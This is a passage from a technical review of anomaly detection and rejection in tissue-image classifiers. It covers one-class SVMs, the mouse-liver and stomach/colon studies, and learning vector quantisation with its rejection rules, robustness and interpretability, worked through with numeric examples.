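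### A boundary around healthy liver

One-class detectors skip the reconstruction. They turn ordinary patches into embeddings and learn a boundary around them. A common choice is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which gives a new embedding *z* the score

*f*(*z*) = *w*₁ exp(−*γ*‖*z* − *z*₁‖²) + … + *w*ₘ exp(−*γ*‖*z* − *z*ₘ‖²) − *ρ*.

The points *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are retained training embeddings, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are their weights, *γ* controls how fast their influence fades with distance, and *ρ* sets the boundary. A negative score means the patch is anomalous. Suppose there are two retained points, far apart, each with a weight of 0.5, and that *γ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.3. An embedding at a distance of 0.5 from one of them scores about 0.39 − 0.3 = 0.09 and passes. At a distance of 1, it scores about 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12, and the detector flags it. Far from all retained points, every term except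 −*ρ* approaches zero, so the detector cannot become confident about distant inputs as a ReLU network can.

The boundary is only useful if disease changes the embedding more than ordinary variation does. In *Learning image representations for anomaly detection*, Zingman, Stierstorfer and colleagues (2022) doubted that networks trained on everyday photographs meet this condition. They wanted to find liver damage in mice, and they had large amounts of healthy tissue whose species, organ and stain they already knew. Without labelling any disease, they trained a network to recognise 16 combinations of these labels, such as mouse liver in H&E or mouse kidney in Masson's trichrome, a stain that turns connective tissue blue.

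Zingman and colleagues added a "centre loss" and a colour transfer to the training. The centre loss penalised the squared distance between each healthy mouse-liver embedding and the class average, which pulled those embeddings closer together. The colour transfer gave patches the colour distribution of another class with the same stain, so the network had to rely on tissue structure. They then fitted a one-class SVM to about 7,000 healthy mouse-liver patches per stain and tested it on new healthy liver and on mice with fatty liver disease. The table compares its AUROC with those of other detectors.

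| Detector | Approach | H&E | Trichrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | Reconstruction | 0.596 | 0.843 |
| Deep perceptual autoencoder | Reconstruction, compared through embeddings | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| PatchCore | Distance to stored photograph-trained embeddings | 0.869 | 0.855 |
| DFM | Distribution of photograph-trained embeddings | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| One-class SVM | Photograph-trained embeddings | 0.786 | 0.855 |
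| One-class SVM | Tissue-trained embeddings | 0.973 | 0.990 |

The one-class SVM beat the autoencoder only with embeddings trained on tissue, and did much worse with embeddings trained on photographs. Zingman and colleagues tuned the autoencoder on the test images, which gave it an unfair advantage, but even with its default settings it averaged 0.931 across the two stains, slightly more than DFM. The tuning narrowed the autoencoder's bottleneck from 64 channels to 16, which made the reconstructed images worse but improved detection.

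Zingman and colleagues also found that removing either the centre loss or the colour transfer alone lowered balanced accuracy from 95.9% to about 92.6%. Accuracy fell to 84.2% when the tissue-recognition task left out mouse liver and the centre loss covered all the remaining classes. Training the model to distinguish mouse liver from other tissue therefore seems to matter more than training it on tissue in general.

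Pathology foundation models now provide embeddings already trained on tissue. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues asked, in the title of a comparison that Kahya and colleagues cite, whether these models "bring the end to reconstruction-based approaches". The mouse-liver results suggest that good embeddings can replace reconstruction, at least for that tissue, but Zingman and colleagues did not test a pathology foundation model. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, found a lack of robustness to differences between hospitals in all 20 models they tested. A one-class detector built on such models could therefore flag ordinary tissue from a new scanner as anomalous, as the multi-layer Mahalanobis score did.

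### Rare diseases in stomach and colon biopsies

In a hospital, ordinary tissue includes tissue with common diseases. For *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), Dippel and colleagues collected stomach and colon biopsies from the Charité hospital in Berlin, where the ten most common findings make up about 90% of cases. They trained detectors on 1,973 slides with common findings, using cross-validation so that each slide could also be used for testing. Another 200 slides with rarer findings, including many cancers, were used only for testing.

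They compared two approaches. One measured the distance from each patch to its nearest neighbours among the ordinary patches, using embeddings from CTransPath, a network pretrained on 32,220 pathology slides. The other, called outlier exposure, trained one classifier to tell ordinary stomach patches from patches of prostate, kidney, liver and other organs, and another to do the same for colon. In this approach, a patch's anomaly score was the classifier's probability that it was not ordinary. Each slide's score was the average score of its most anomalous 10% of patches.

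The theorems about detectors that learn from familiar data alone don't apply to outlier exposure, because the classifier also trains on examples from outside the ordinary class. But these examples, such as prostate tissue, are only stand-ins for a rare stomach disease. Dippel and colleagues found that the stand-ins had to be varied but similar enough to ordinary tissue. If they look too different, the classifier can tell them apart from ordinary tissue without learning much about either.

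The table gives AUROCs for separating slides with rare findings from slides with common ones. The embedding row shows the best detector that used CTransPath.

| Detector and test hospital | Stomach | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| CTransPath embeddings, Berlin | 0.950 | 0.898 |
| Outlier exposure, Berlin | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Outlier exposure, Munich, without retraining | 0.945 | 0.859 |

The Munich slides came from a different scanner and laboratory. The stomach detector's score barely dropped on them, although only 28 of its Munich slides had rare findings. The colon detector's score dropped five points, which could be due to the scanner, the stain or a different mix of diseases. Dippel and colleagues report that varying the colours during training and normalising the stain were critical for good results at other hospitals.

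Malignant tumours had the highest AUROCs of all the groups of rare disease. AUROCs were high for carcinomas, lymphomas, sarcomas and metastatic melanomas, although the detector had not been trained on any of them. The detector can flag a case for someone who might diagnose it, though it does not identify the disease itself.

The detector could also save work by clearing the least anomalous cases without review. The next table shows the share of ordinary cases it would clear at thresholds that catch a given share of rare ones. The last column leaves out two colon conditions that the detector can barely pick up: pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection.

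| Rare cases caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, without the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

Dippel and colleagues go too far when they conclude that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be diagnosed automatically "without the risk of missing" rarer diseases. They set the threshold just low enough to catch every rare case in their own data, so it could not miss any there. Even if a threshold fixed in advance misses none of 100 rare cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. The one-third figure also applies only to the stomach.

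### Naming known lesions and flagging the rest

Both detectors give each patch a single score, so a pathologist learns that the tissue is unusual but not what is wrong with it. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a system for mouse livers that names known lesions and flags unknown ones on the same map. The team included two of Zingman's co-authors and Matthias Hein, who co-wrote the ReLU network proof described earlier.

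Their dataset contains 742 H&E slides from 44 animal studies. A veterinary pathologist reviewed outlines of healthy tissue and nine kinds of lesion: apoptosis (the orderly death of single cells), ballooning (swollen cells), vacuolation (small bubbles inside cells), fibrosis, inflammation, large and small fat droplets, cell division and necrosis (dead tissue). Other classes covered artefacts and places without tissue, such as vessels and background. Every pixel inside an outline has a class, but the outlines cover only selected regions of each slide. The test slides came from studies that supplied no training or validation slides.

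To test the system on unknown findings, Graf and colleagues kept apoptosis and artefacts out of training. The test set has only 78 outlines of these, with a combined area of about 0.21 square millimetres. The other classes average 1,101 outlines each across the whole dataset.

The system first assigns each pixel to a known class using DINOv2, a large network pretrained on photographs. It adapts DINOv2 to liver by training a few small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. It averages the output over 36 shifted views of each region. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's embedding to the mean of the predicted class, and labels the pixel unknown if the distance exceeds a threshold. Graf and colleagues ruled out nearest-neighbour scores and ensembles because they would need too much graphics memory on whole slides.

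Each predicted class has its own threshold, because a single threshold could reject most of a rare, varied class. Suppose the training data contain 990,000 healthy pixels and 10,000 ballooning ones, and that ballooning varies much more. A single threshold that rejects the most distant 1% of all pixels could reject nearly all the ballooning and hardly any healthy tissue. Separate thresholds that each reject 1% of their class would reject 9,900 healthy pixels and 100 ballooning ones. However, a more varied class gets a higher threshold, so the system can mistake unknown tissue for that class.

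Both effects appeared in the tests. The table gives the share of each kind of tissue that received each label, averaged over five training runs.

| True tissue | Label given | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Any lesion, known or unknown | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Known lesion | Healthy | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Known lesion | A different known lesion | 1.27% | 2.26% |
| Known lesion | Unknown | 33.86% | 3.64% |
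| Apoptosis or artefact | Healthy | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| Apoptosis or artefact | A known lesion | 0.32% | 10.51% |
| Apoptosis or artefact | Unknown (correct) | 99.54% | 89.38% |

Separate thresholds made the system much better at naming known lesions, but it also now labelled about a tenth of the unknown tissue as a known lesion. Graf and colleagues accept this because known lesions are more common, and because either label brings the tissue to a pathologist's attention. Their measure of missed disease, which counts only tissue labelled healthy, averages 0.16% over the eight known lesions and the combined unknown class.

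The distance score mattered far more for safety than the choice of threshold. With separate thresholds, the Mahalanobis distance labelled 0.11% of the unknown tissue healthy, compared with 4.0% for energy, 6.9% for the maximum softmax probability and 10.9% for a one-class SVM. This large advantage was measured on only two kinds of unknown finding and a very small area of tissue. Graf and colleagues also chose the share of pixels each threshold keeps by minimising error on the test set. They did this for every method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but error rates on new slides would probably be higher.

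As with curated patch sets, the error rates don't cover tissue that annotators left unmarked. On whole slides, the system did find previously unmarked apoptotic cells, which a pathologist confirmed. In a toxicity study of a drug candidate, it also found that vacuolation increased with dose, as the original pathologist had reported. Zingman and colleagues' detector had found a similar overall amount of damage in the same study but could not identify which lesions caused it.

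### Odd but harmless tissue, and disease that looks normal

The main objection to anomaly detection is that it flags rare but harmless tissue and misses disease that resembles normal tissue. Both errors occur in these studies, and common tissue also causes some of the false alarms.

Healthy liver cells that store little glycogen, a form of sugar, look denser and pinker than the glycogen-rich cells that dominated Graf and colleagues' training data. Their system labelled some of this tissue unknown and some of it necrotic. They write that the unknown label "is not an error" because the tissue does differ from most of the training data. That fairly describes what the detector measures, but they define healthy tissue with any lesion label as a false positive, and a pathologist would still have to look at it.

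Graf and colleagues also ran the system on six whole slides from untreated animals. Most of the false alarms lay along tissue edges or were smaller than a nucleus, and they suggest filtering these out afterwards. They do not give a false-alarm rate for these slides. Although it was trained on ordinary tissue, Zingman and colleagues' detector also flagged harmless folds, blood, vessels and tissue edges in healthy livers.

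Their system also missed mild disease. They gave mice a chemical that damages the liver and examined some of them 4, 8 and 12 weeks after treatment ended. A pathologist still found slight inflammation in these recovering livers, but the detector's results were no different from those for healthy ones. The detector scores a slide by the share of patches it flags, and on the trichrome stain used here it wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy patches. A slide with 20,000 healthy patches would therefore have about 600 false alarms, and another 20 flagged patches from a small inflamed area would hardly change the total.

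The colon study missed different diseases. Spirochaetosis appears only as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the tissue surface. Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, two kinds of bowel inflammation, are so subtle that pathologists use special stains to diagnose them. Other diseases change the arrangement of the colon's glands over an area larger than a patch, so the abnormality may not be visible in any single patch.

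Dippel and colleagues' heatmaps often left artefacts unmarked or only partly marked, and patch-level AUROC was lower for artefacts than for disease. This is an advantage for a detector meant to find disease. The detector may have responded less strongly to artefacts because they also occurred on the ordinary training slides. If so, developers could reduce false alarms by adding more harmless variation to the training set, as Zingman and colleagues propose for folds and blood vessels.

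More variety in the training tissue may also make a detector miss disease. If it learns to accept dense, pink liver because some healthy animals store little glycogen, it may also accept early necrosis that looks similar. Neither mouse-liver study measured this effect, which would require test slides that contain both the harmless variation and the disease it resembles.

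## How learning vector quantisation classifies and rejects

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) builds distance into the classifier itself, whereas the detectors described so far work on top of a finished classifier or alongside one. LVQ stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each new patch the label of the nearest one. The same distances can indicate whether the patch resembles any trained class, so LVQ seems to need no separate detector. How well this works depends on which distances the classifier compares and the space in which it measures them.

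### Kohonen's training rule

Teuvo Kohonen introduced LVQ in the 1980s. He started from vector quantisation, which summarises a large data set by a small number of representative points, or prototypes. Ordinary vector quantisation ignores labels and puts the prototypes where the data are dense. Kohonen gave each prototype a class label. He wanted the area closest to the muscle prototypes, for example, to match the area where muscle is the most probable class. Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden set out this reasoning in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?* (2017).

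Developers choose the number of prototypes in advance, with at least one for each class. The simplest version, LVQ1, then goes through the training patches one at a time. For each patch *x*, it finds the nearest prototype *w* and moves it to

*w* + *α*(*x* − *w*) if the labels match, or *w* − *α*(*x* − *w*) if they don't,

where *α* is a small step size. A prototype with the right label moves towards the patch, and one with the wrong label moves away.

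Suppose a single number describes each patch, the muscle prototype is at 0 and the stroma prototype is at 10. The boundary between the classes is halfway, at 5. A training patch of muscle at 6 is closer to the stroma prototype, so the classifier wrongly labels it stroma. With *α* = 0.1, the stroma prototype moves from 10 to 10.4, and the boundary moves to 5.2. Repeating this step would eventually put the patch on the muscle side.

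LVQ1 often works well, but Villmann and colleagues call it a heuristic, because no well-defined measure of error exists that its steps reduce.

### Generalised LVQ

In the mid-1990s, Sato and Yamada supplied such a measure with generalised LVQ (GLVQ). For each training patch, it uses the distance *d*⁺ to the nearest prototype of the right class and the distance *d*⁻ to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. These are usually squared distances. GLVQ combines them into

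*μ* = (*d*⁺ − *d*⁻) / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻).

This value lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the classifier labels the patch correctly. The total loss is the sum of *f*(*μ*) over all training patches, where *f* is an increasing function. If *f* is a steep S-shaped curve, the loss approximates the number of errors. If *f*(*μ*) is *μ*, the loss also falls when the nearest prototype of the correct class moves closer to a patch that GLVQ already labels correctly.

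GLVQ reduces the loss by moving both prototypes. With *f*(*μ*) = *μ*, the correct prototype *w*⁺ moves towards the patch by 4*αd*⁻/(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)² times its distance from the patch. The wrong prototype *w*⁻ moves away by 4*αd*⁺/(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)² times its distance. For the muscle patch at 6, the squared distances *d*⁺ and *d*⁻ are 36 and 16, so *μ* is 0.38. With *α* = 1, the muscle prototype moves from 0 to 0.14, the stroma prototype moves from 10 to 10.21, and *μ* falls to 0.32.

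An outlying training patch moves a prototype much further in LVQ1 than in GLVQ. The LVQ1 step grows with distance, so a stray muscle patch at −100 would pull the muscle prototype from 0 to −10 if *α* were 0.1. In GLVQ, the squared sum in the denominator shrinks the step, and the same patch would move the prototype by only 0.01 even with *α* = 1.

### Learning the distance

Plain GLVQ gives every feature the same weight, even if some of them say nothing about the class. Matrix LVQ learns the weights during training. It multiplies patches and prototypes by a matrix *Ω* before it compares them:

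*d*(*x*, *w*) = ‖*Ωx* − *Ωw*‖².

Training adjusts *Ω* and the prototypes together to reduce the GLVQ cost. The formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, but its weights are the ones that best separate the trained classes.

No such matrix makes raw pixels easy to compare. If a patch of muscle shifts sideways by half the width of a fibre, dark and light pixels swap, so its distance from the original patch is large even though the tissue is the same. Developers therefore often put LVQ on top of a deep network and measure distances between embeddings.

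Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trained a convolutional network with an ordinary softmax layer. They then fixed its weights and replaced that layer with GLVQ, using one prototype per class. GLVQ was about as accurate as the softmax layer. It labelled 79.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79.0% for softmax, and 97.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 98.2%.

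### Relative similarity and a distance limit

Let *d*₁ be the distance from a new patch to the nearest prototype and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Relative similarity (RelSim) is

RelSim = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁).

RelSim is 1 when the patch coincides with a prototype and 0 when the patch is on the boundary between two classes. The classifier refuses the patch if RelSim is below a threshold. A simpler rule is to refuse the patch if *d*₁ exceeds a limit, whatever the value of *d*₂. A developer could also use the negative distances as raw scores in a softmax and refuse patches with low confidence.

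The table applies all three to the prototypes at 0 and 10. Suppose nearly all muscle patches lie between −3 and 3, so that tissue at −10 or −100 is unfamiliar. The distances are squared, so the limit of 36 on *d*₁ corresponds to six units.

| Patch at | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Softmax confidence | RelSim | RelSim threshold of 0.5 | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | almost 100% | 0.98 | accepts | accepts |
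| 4 | 16 | 36 | almost 100% | 0.38 | refuses | accepts |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 | refuses | accepts |
| −10 | 100 | 400 | almost 100% | 0.60 | accepts | refuses |
| −100 | 10,000 | 12,100 | almost 100% | 0.10 | refuses | refuses |

Storing prototypes does not stop the softmax from failing in the same way as the ReLU networks described earlier, because the softmax depends on the difference *d*₂ − *d*₁. For a patch on the muscle side, this difference is 100 − 20*x*, which grows without limit as the patch moves farther left.

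RelSim divides the same difference by the sum of the squared distances. The sum grows faster than the difference, so RelSim eventually falls towards zero, but slowly. A threshold of 0.5 accepts any patch whose second squared distance is at least three times the first. For muscle, that covers everything from −13.66 to 3.66, including the patch at −10, which is more than three times as far out as nearly all real muscle.

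The accepted range depends on how far apart the prototypes are, not on how much the muscle patches vary. If the other prototype were at 100 instead of 10, the range would stretch from −136.6 to 36.6. RelSim therefore accepts the widest range around classes that look least like the others in the training set. In the colorectal patches that might be fat, so an unlabelled tissue that vaguely resembles fat could easily be accepted as fat.

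A stricter threshold of 0.9 narrows the range to between −2.98 and 1.87, but it would also refuse muscle patches at 2 or 3. The distance limit has the opposite weakness, because it refuses patches at −10 and −100 but accepts the patch at 5, which is equally close to both prototypes. Each class may also need its own distance limit, as in the mouse-liver system of Graf and colleagues.

Both rules depend on the prototypes lying among the patches of their class. Villmann and colleagues note that GLVQ often produces such prototypes but doesn't guarantee it. Prototypes at −20 and 30 would keep the boundary at 5, so every patch would get the same label as before. But a typical muscle patch at 0 would then have a RelSim of 0.38 and a squared distance of 400, so both rules would refuse it. One remedy Villmann and colleagues describe is to include each training patch's distance to its nearest prototype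 in the training loss, which pulls the prototypes towards the data.

Another version of GLVQ learns its thresholds along with its prototypes. Developers set penalties for wrong labels, refusals and outliers, an approach similar to Chow's rule. The model still learns these thresholds only from familiar patches.

### Accuracy on the patches that remain

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014), in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared these rules on five small data sets. One was artificial and consisted of two overlapping clouds of points with added noise. The others contained small patches of outdoor photographs, photographs of 20 rotating objects, light spectra for estimating fat content, and the records of 306 breast cancer patients. They trained plain GLVQ, matrix LVQ and a probabilistic version, each with one prototype per class.

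Besides RelSim and the distance limit, they tested the distance from a point to the class boundary, which is |*d*₂ − *d*₁| divided by twice the distance between the two prototypes. A combined rule refused a point if it was too close to the boundary or too far from every prototype. They raised each threshold step by step and measured accuracy on the points the classifier still accepted.

Fischer and colleagues knew the true class probabilities for the artificial data, so they could calculate the best possible rule. RelSim, the boundary distance and the combined rule all came close to it. The combined rule did best in nearly every test, but it had an advantage because the researchers searched for its best pair of thresholds. RelSim needs only one threshold and did about as well in most cases, especially with matrix LVQ. The distance limit alone did poorly on every data set.

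These results are good evidence that RelSim finds likely mistakes on familiar data, but weak evidence about unfamiliar tissue, because every test point had one of the trained labels. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the distance limit did poorly because the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. On a whole slide with thousands of unlabelled patches, outliers could outnumber ambiguous points. Oh and colleagues found a similar reversal between withheld tissue and mistakes on known tissue.

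### Telling ambiguous patches from unfamiliar ones

A pathologist can't tell from a low RelSim why the classifier refused a patch. In the example, RelSim is low both at 5, between the prototypes, and at −100, far from both. The pathologist might settle the first case by choosing between muscle and stroma, but would have to consider other tissues in the second.

Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*, worked out a way to separate the two. They start from the shape of the accepted region. With two prototypes a distance *D* apart and a RelSim threshold *θ*, the accepted points around each prototype form a ball with radius

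*r* = *D*√(1 − *θ*²) / (2*θ*).

For *D* = 10 and *θ* = 0.5, the radius is 8.66. The ball's centre is farther from the other class than the prototype is. For muscle, the centre is at −5, which gives the range from −13.66 to 3.66.

Rejected points count as borderline if they lie inside a double cone that has a tip at each prototype and widens to the radius *r* halfway between them. All other rejected points count as outliers. In one dimension, patches between 3.66 and 6.34 are borderline, and patches below −13.66 or above 23.66 are outliers. With a second feature, a patch halfway between the prototypes but off to one side would be borderline at a sideways distance of 5 and an outlier at 12.

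Brinkrolf and colleagues tested this with matrix LVQ on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, using 32 steroid measurements to separate benign tumours from malignant ones. As they raised the threshold, the classifier at first refused only borderline cases, and its accuracy on the rest improved. It began refusing outliers at a threshold of about 0.7. Refusing more of them soon stopped helping, which suggests that the data contained few real outliers.

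They therefore made artificial ones by altering samples that the classifier had accepted. The table shows the results. For the last three rows, they changed five of the 32 measurements.

| Alteration | Borderline | Outlier | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix a benign and a malignant sample 60:40 | 82.0% | 0.1% | 17.9% |
| Swap measurements with a sample of the other class | 25.9% | 5.4% | 68.8% |
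| Add weak noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 5.6% | 2.2% | 92.3% |
| Add strong noise (standard deviation 5) | 6.8% | 60.8% | 32.4% |

The labels matched the causes well. Mixtures were nearly always labelled borderline when the classifier refused them, and strong noise mostly produced outliers. But the classifier still accepted about a third of the samples with strong noise, and the learned matrix probably explains many of these acceptances. Brinkrolf and colleagues report that the effect of altering a measurement depended on how much relevance matrix LVQ assigned to it. When they left out the matrix, noise in any measurement was likely to produce an outlier.

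The method has so far only been worked out for two classes, and a tissue classifier usually has more. (Brinkrolf and colleagues call the uncertainty about borderline samples aleatoric and the uncertainty about outliers epistemic. Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden use the two words the other way round.)

### Robust labels are not safe refusals

Some kinds of LVQ are robust, meaning that small changes to an image rarely change its label, but this doesn't imply that they refuse unfamiliar inputs. Supporters of LVQ often point to its robustness, and Villmann, Almeida and colleagues (2022) write in *Machine Learning and Information Theoretic Methods for Molecular Biology and Medicine* that it is "certainly useful" for detecting and refusing outliers.

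In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) tested the robustness of LVQ models with nine methods that search for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. They used images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging method when changes stay within a given limit. The limit applies either to the overall size of the change (its Euclidean length) or to the change in any single pixel. Tangent LVQ uses flat surfaces as prototypes instead of points.

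| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Overall change up to 1.5 | Change per pixel up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Network trained on attacked images | 99% | 52% | 93% |
| GLVQ, 1 prototype per class | 83% | 49% | 2% |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per class | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| Tangent LVQ, 10 prototypes per class | 97% | 77% | 4% |
| Matrix LVQ, 49 prototypes per class | 93% | 3% | 0% |

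Tangent LVQ and GLVQ with many prototypes withstood overall changes better than either network, without any special training. They did badly against attacks that could change many pixels slightly, which the second network had been trained on. Many of the altered digits that fooled them looked like a blend of two digits, so in those cases the classifiers changed their answer after a meaningful change to the image.

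Later work added guarantees of this robustness. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022), by Voráček and Hein, reports the best results at the time among methods with deterministic guarantees for overall changes to these digits. According to Khan and colleagues, a version using a perceptual distance guaranteed correct labels for 40.5% of CIFAR-10 images, while an adversarially trained network was 9.8% accurate under attack.

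The basic guarantee comes from the hypothesis margin, which is half the difference between the two unsquared distances. If the classifier labels a patch correctly, no change smaller than the margin can alter the label. The muscle patch at 1 is 1 unit from one prototype and 9 from the other, so its margin is 4.

The unfamiliar patch at −100 is 100 and 110 units away, which gives a margin of 5. By this measure, the label "muscle" is more secure at −100 than at 1. A small change to the patch at −100 won't switch its label to "stroma", but the patch isn't muscle. A developer who used the margin as a measure of confidence would accept the unfamiliar patch before the real muscle at 1.

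### When unfamiliar tissue lands next to a prototype

In the examples so far, unfamiliar tissue was far from every prototype, but a learned distance can place it close to one. Suppose each patch has two features, with the muscle prototype at (0, 0) and the stroma prototype at (10, 0). The second feature does not help separate muscle from stroma, so matrix LVQ multiplies it by 0.1. A patch of nerve at (1, 20) differs from both classes mainly in that feature.

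| Distance used for the nerve patch | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | RelSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the learned matrix | 401 | 481 | 0.09 |
| With the learned matrix | 5 | 85 | 0.89 |

Adding the matrix makes both rules accept the nerve, which they otherwise reject. This is consistent with how matrix LVQ is trained, since its loss function includes nothing about nerves. Saralajew and colleagues describe the method's tendency to collapse features in this way. They think it may improve accuracy on new data of familiar kinds, but also suggest it as one reason for matrix LVQ's poor robustness. The collapse can leave other directions in which a tiny change to the image moves it a long way after multiplication by the matrix.

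A deep network can even give the nerve exactly the same embedding as an ordinary muscle patch, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that each class centre is then equally far from both inputs. RelSim, the distance limit, the hypothesis margin and any other rule that uses only the embedding must therefore give both the same result. More prototypes or a better threshold would not help, because the information that distinguished the nerve from muscle remains only in the image or in earlier layers of the network.

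A robust network can still make this error, because robustness only limits how far apart the network moves similar images. Khan and colleagues prove that if a network stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, and the LVQ classifier tolerates changes up to *ε* in the embedding, the whole system tolerates changes up to *ε*/*L* in the image. With *ε* = 4 and *L* = 2, the guarantee covers changes up to 2. To detect unfamiliar tissue, the network must also keep different images from moving close together.

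A network that gives every image the same embedding satisfies the limit, with *L* = 0, but can't detect anything. Khan and colleagues give this extreme case as a reason not to rely on the limit alone. Their training method adds noise to each training image and penalises the network if the embedding moves too far. The classification loss discourages the network from giving every image the same embedding, because the trained classes must stay apart, but it doesn't stop the network from embedding nerve in the same place as muscle.

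The method improved robustness on the digits. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2, GLVQ with the constrained network kept about 53% accuracy, while all the unconstrained systems fell almost to zero. The results on photographs were weaker. On CIFAR-10, one of the attacks needed the same average change to fool GLVQ with and without the constraint. The network also broke the limit on 95% of the sampled pairs of CIFAR-10 images, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the constraint lowered GLVQ's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 67.2%.

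These experiments don't include images from unknown classes, so they can't show whether the constraint makes rejection better or worse. For rejection, the network needs a limit on how much it shrinks distances between images, as well as on how much it stretches them. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) shows that a distance-based output layer does not limit shrinking by itself, even when trained together with the network, and uses spectral normalisation to preserve distances better. Developers could apply the same technique to the network that feeds an LVQ classifier, though its limits are loose in deep networks.

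### What a prototype shows a pathologist

The other common argument for LVQ is that people can check its decisions. A pathologist who doubts a label could look at the nearest prototype and judge whether the patch resembles it. This could catch some errors that no distance rule can. If the classifier labels a nerve as muscle, the two may have identical embeddings, but a pathologist can still see the difference between the images.

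That only works if the prototype is a recognisable picture. In *Abstracts of the 17th Mittweida Workshop on Computational Intelligence and Beyond* (Schleif, Franke and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a 2025 workshop, Benjamin Paassen, one of Khan's co-authors, writes that even on CIFAR-10, prototypes typically look like "random pixel mush" and that a classifier needs many of them for reasonable accuracy. Training moves each prototype to wherever it reduces the loss, whether or not the result looks like a real image.

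A deep network may reduce the number of prototypes, but it makes the distance hard to explain. In Paassen's example, a ship and an aeroplane both appear against blue and white backgrounds. Their pixels are similar, so the network has to learn to move the two pictures apart. A person looking at both pictures then can't see why the network places one of them closer to a new image.

Khan and colleagues keep their prototypes as images. They start each one from a randomly chosen training image, adjust its pixels during training and pass it through the network whenever they need its embedding. They consider these prototypes interpretable, but adjusting the pixels can make an image look less natural. Median LVQ avoids this by using only real training images as prototypes, so for tissue, every prototype would be a patch that a pathologist could recognise. However, training can then no longer move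 prototypes in small steps and must search among the training images. Paassen tried a new search method, but his first experiments suggest that it is much slower than existing methods and may not improve accuracy.

Even a clear prototype helps only if someone compares the patch with it. Nobody will do this for 20,000 patches, and nobody has a reason to check a patch of nerve that the rejection rule has accepted. Paassen argues that the final proof of interpretability must come from studies of whether users can assess and predict what these classifiers do. For tissue, such a study could show pathologists patches next to their nearest prototypes and count how many wrongly accepted patches they notice.

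## Tests of prototype-based classifiers on tissue images

No published study appears to have trained an LVQ classifier on isolated tissue patches and run it over whole slides. Researchers have tested LVQ on other medical data, and they have tested other prototype-based methods on tissue. The largest of these tissue tests covers about 14,000 slides, but its detector accepts or refuses each slide as a whole.

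### LVQ on medical data other than tissue

*Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) reports a test on the 147 adrenal tumours and 32 steroid measurements that Brinkrolf and colleagues later used. The researchers trained matrix LVQ with one prototype per class on 1,000 random splits, each leaving about 15 cases for testing. As they refused more cases, accuracy on the rest was comparable to that of a support vector machine with a reject option. LVQ stored only two points, compared with an average of 31 for the support vector machine. However, each of the 32 measurements has a medical meaning, unlike the individual pixels in a tissue patch.

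*Identification of sarcomatoid differentiation in renal cell carcinoma by machine learning* applied LVQ to MRI scans of 24 kidney tumours to find those with an aggressive, spindle-celled component. A nine-by-nine map of values represented each tumour. The researchers tried all 134,596 ways of setting six tumours aside for validation. In eight of them, the model was at least 83% accurate on both the training and the validation tumours, which for validation means at least five of the six correct. A result from one of those eight splits is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new tumour.

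*Reliable Classification Learning for Medical Data Analysis Using Prototype-Based Models* (2025) describes LVQ variants that sort breast cancers into subtypes by gene activity. The learned feature weights helped detect and reduce unwanted distortions in the data. The study used no images, but a similar check might expose a tissue classifier that relies on colour or file compression.

### Prototypes as class averages

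Prototypical networks came out of research on learning from very few examples. The network converts a few labelled patches into embeddings and averages the embeddings in each class to get that class's prototype. A new patch gets the label of the nearest prototype. LVQ adjusts its prototypes in response to errors, whereas a prototypical network trains the embedding and computes the prototypes as averages.

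An average can represent a class poorly when the class has more than one typical appearance. Suppose a single number represents each patch, and muscle lies near 0 on one scanner and near 10 on another, while stroma lies near 5. The average for muscle is then about 5, the same as for stroma. An extension from 2021, aimed at differences between scanners, uses *k*-means clustering to give each class several prototypes. In the example, muscle would get one near 0 and one near 10.

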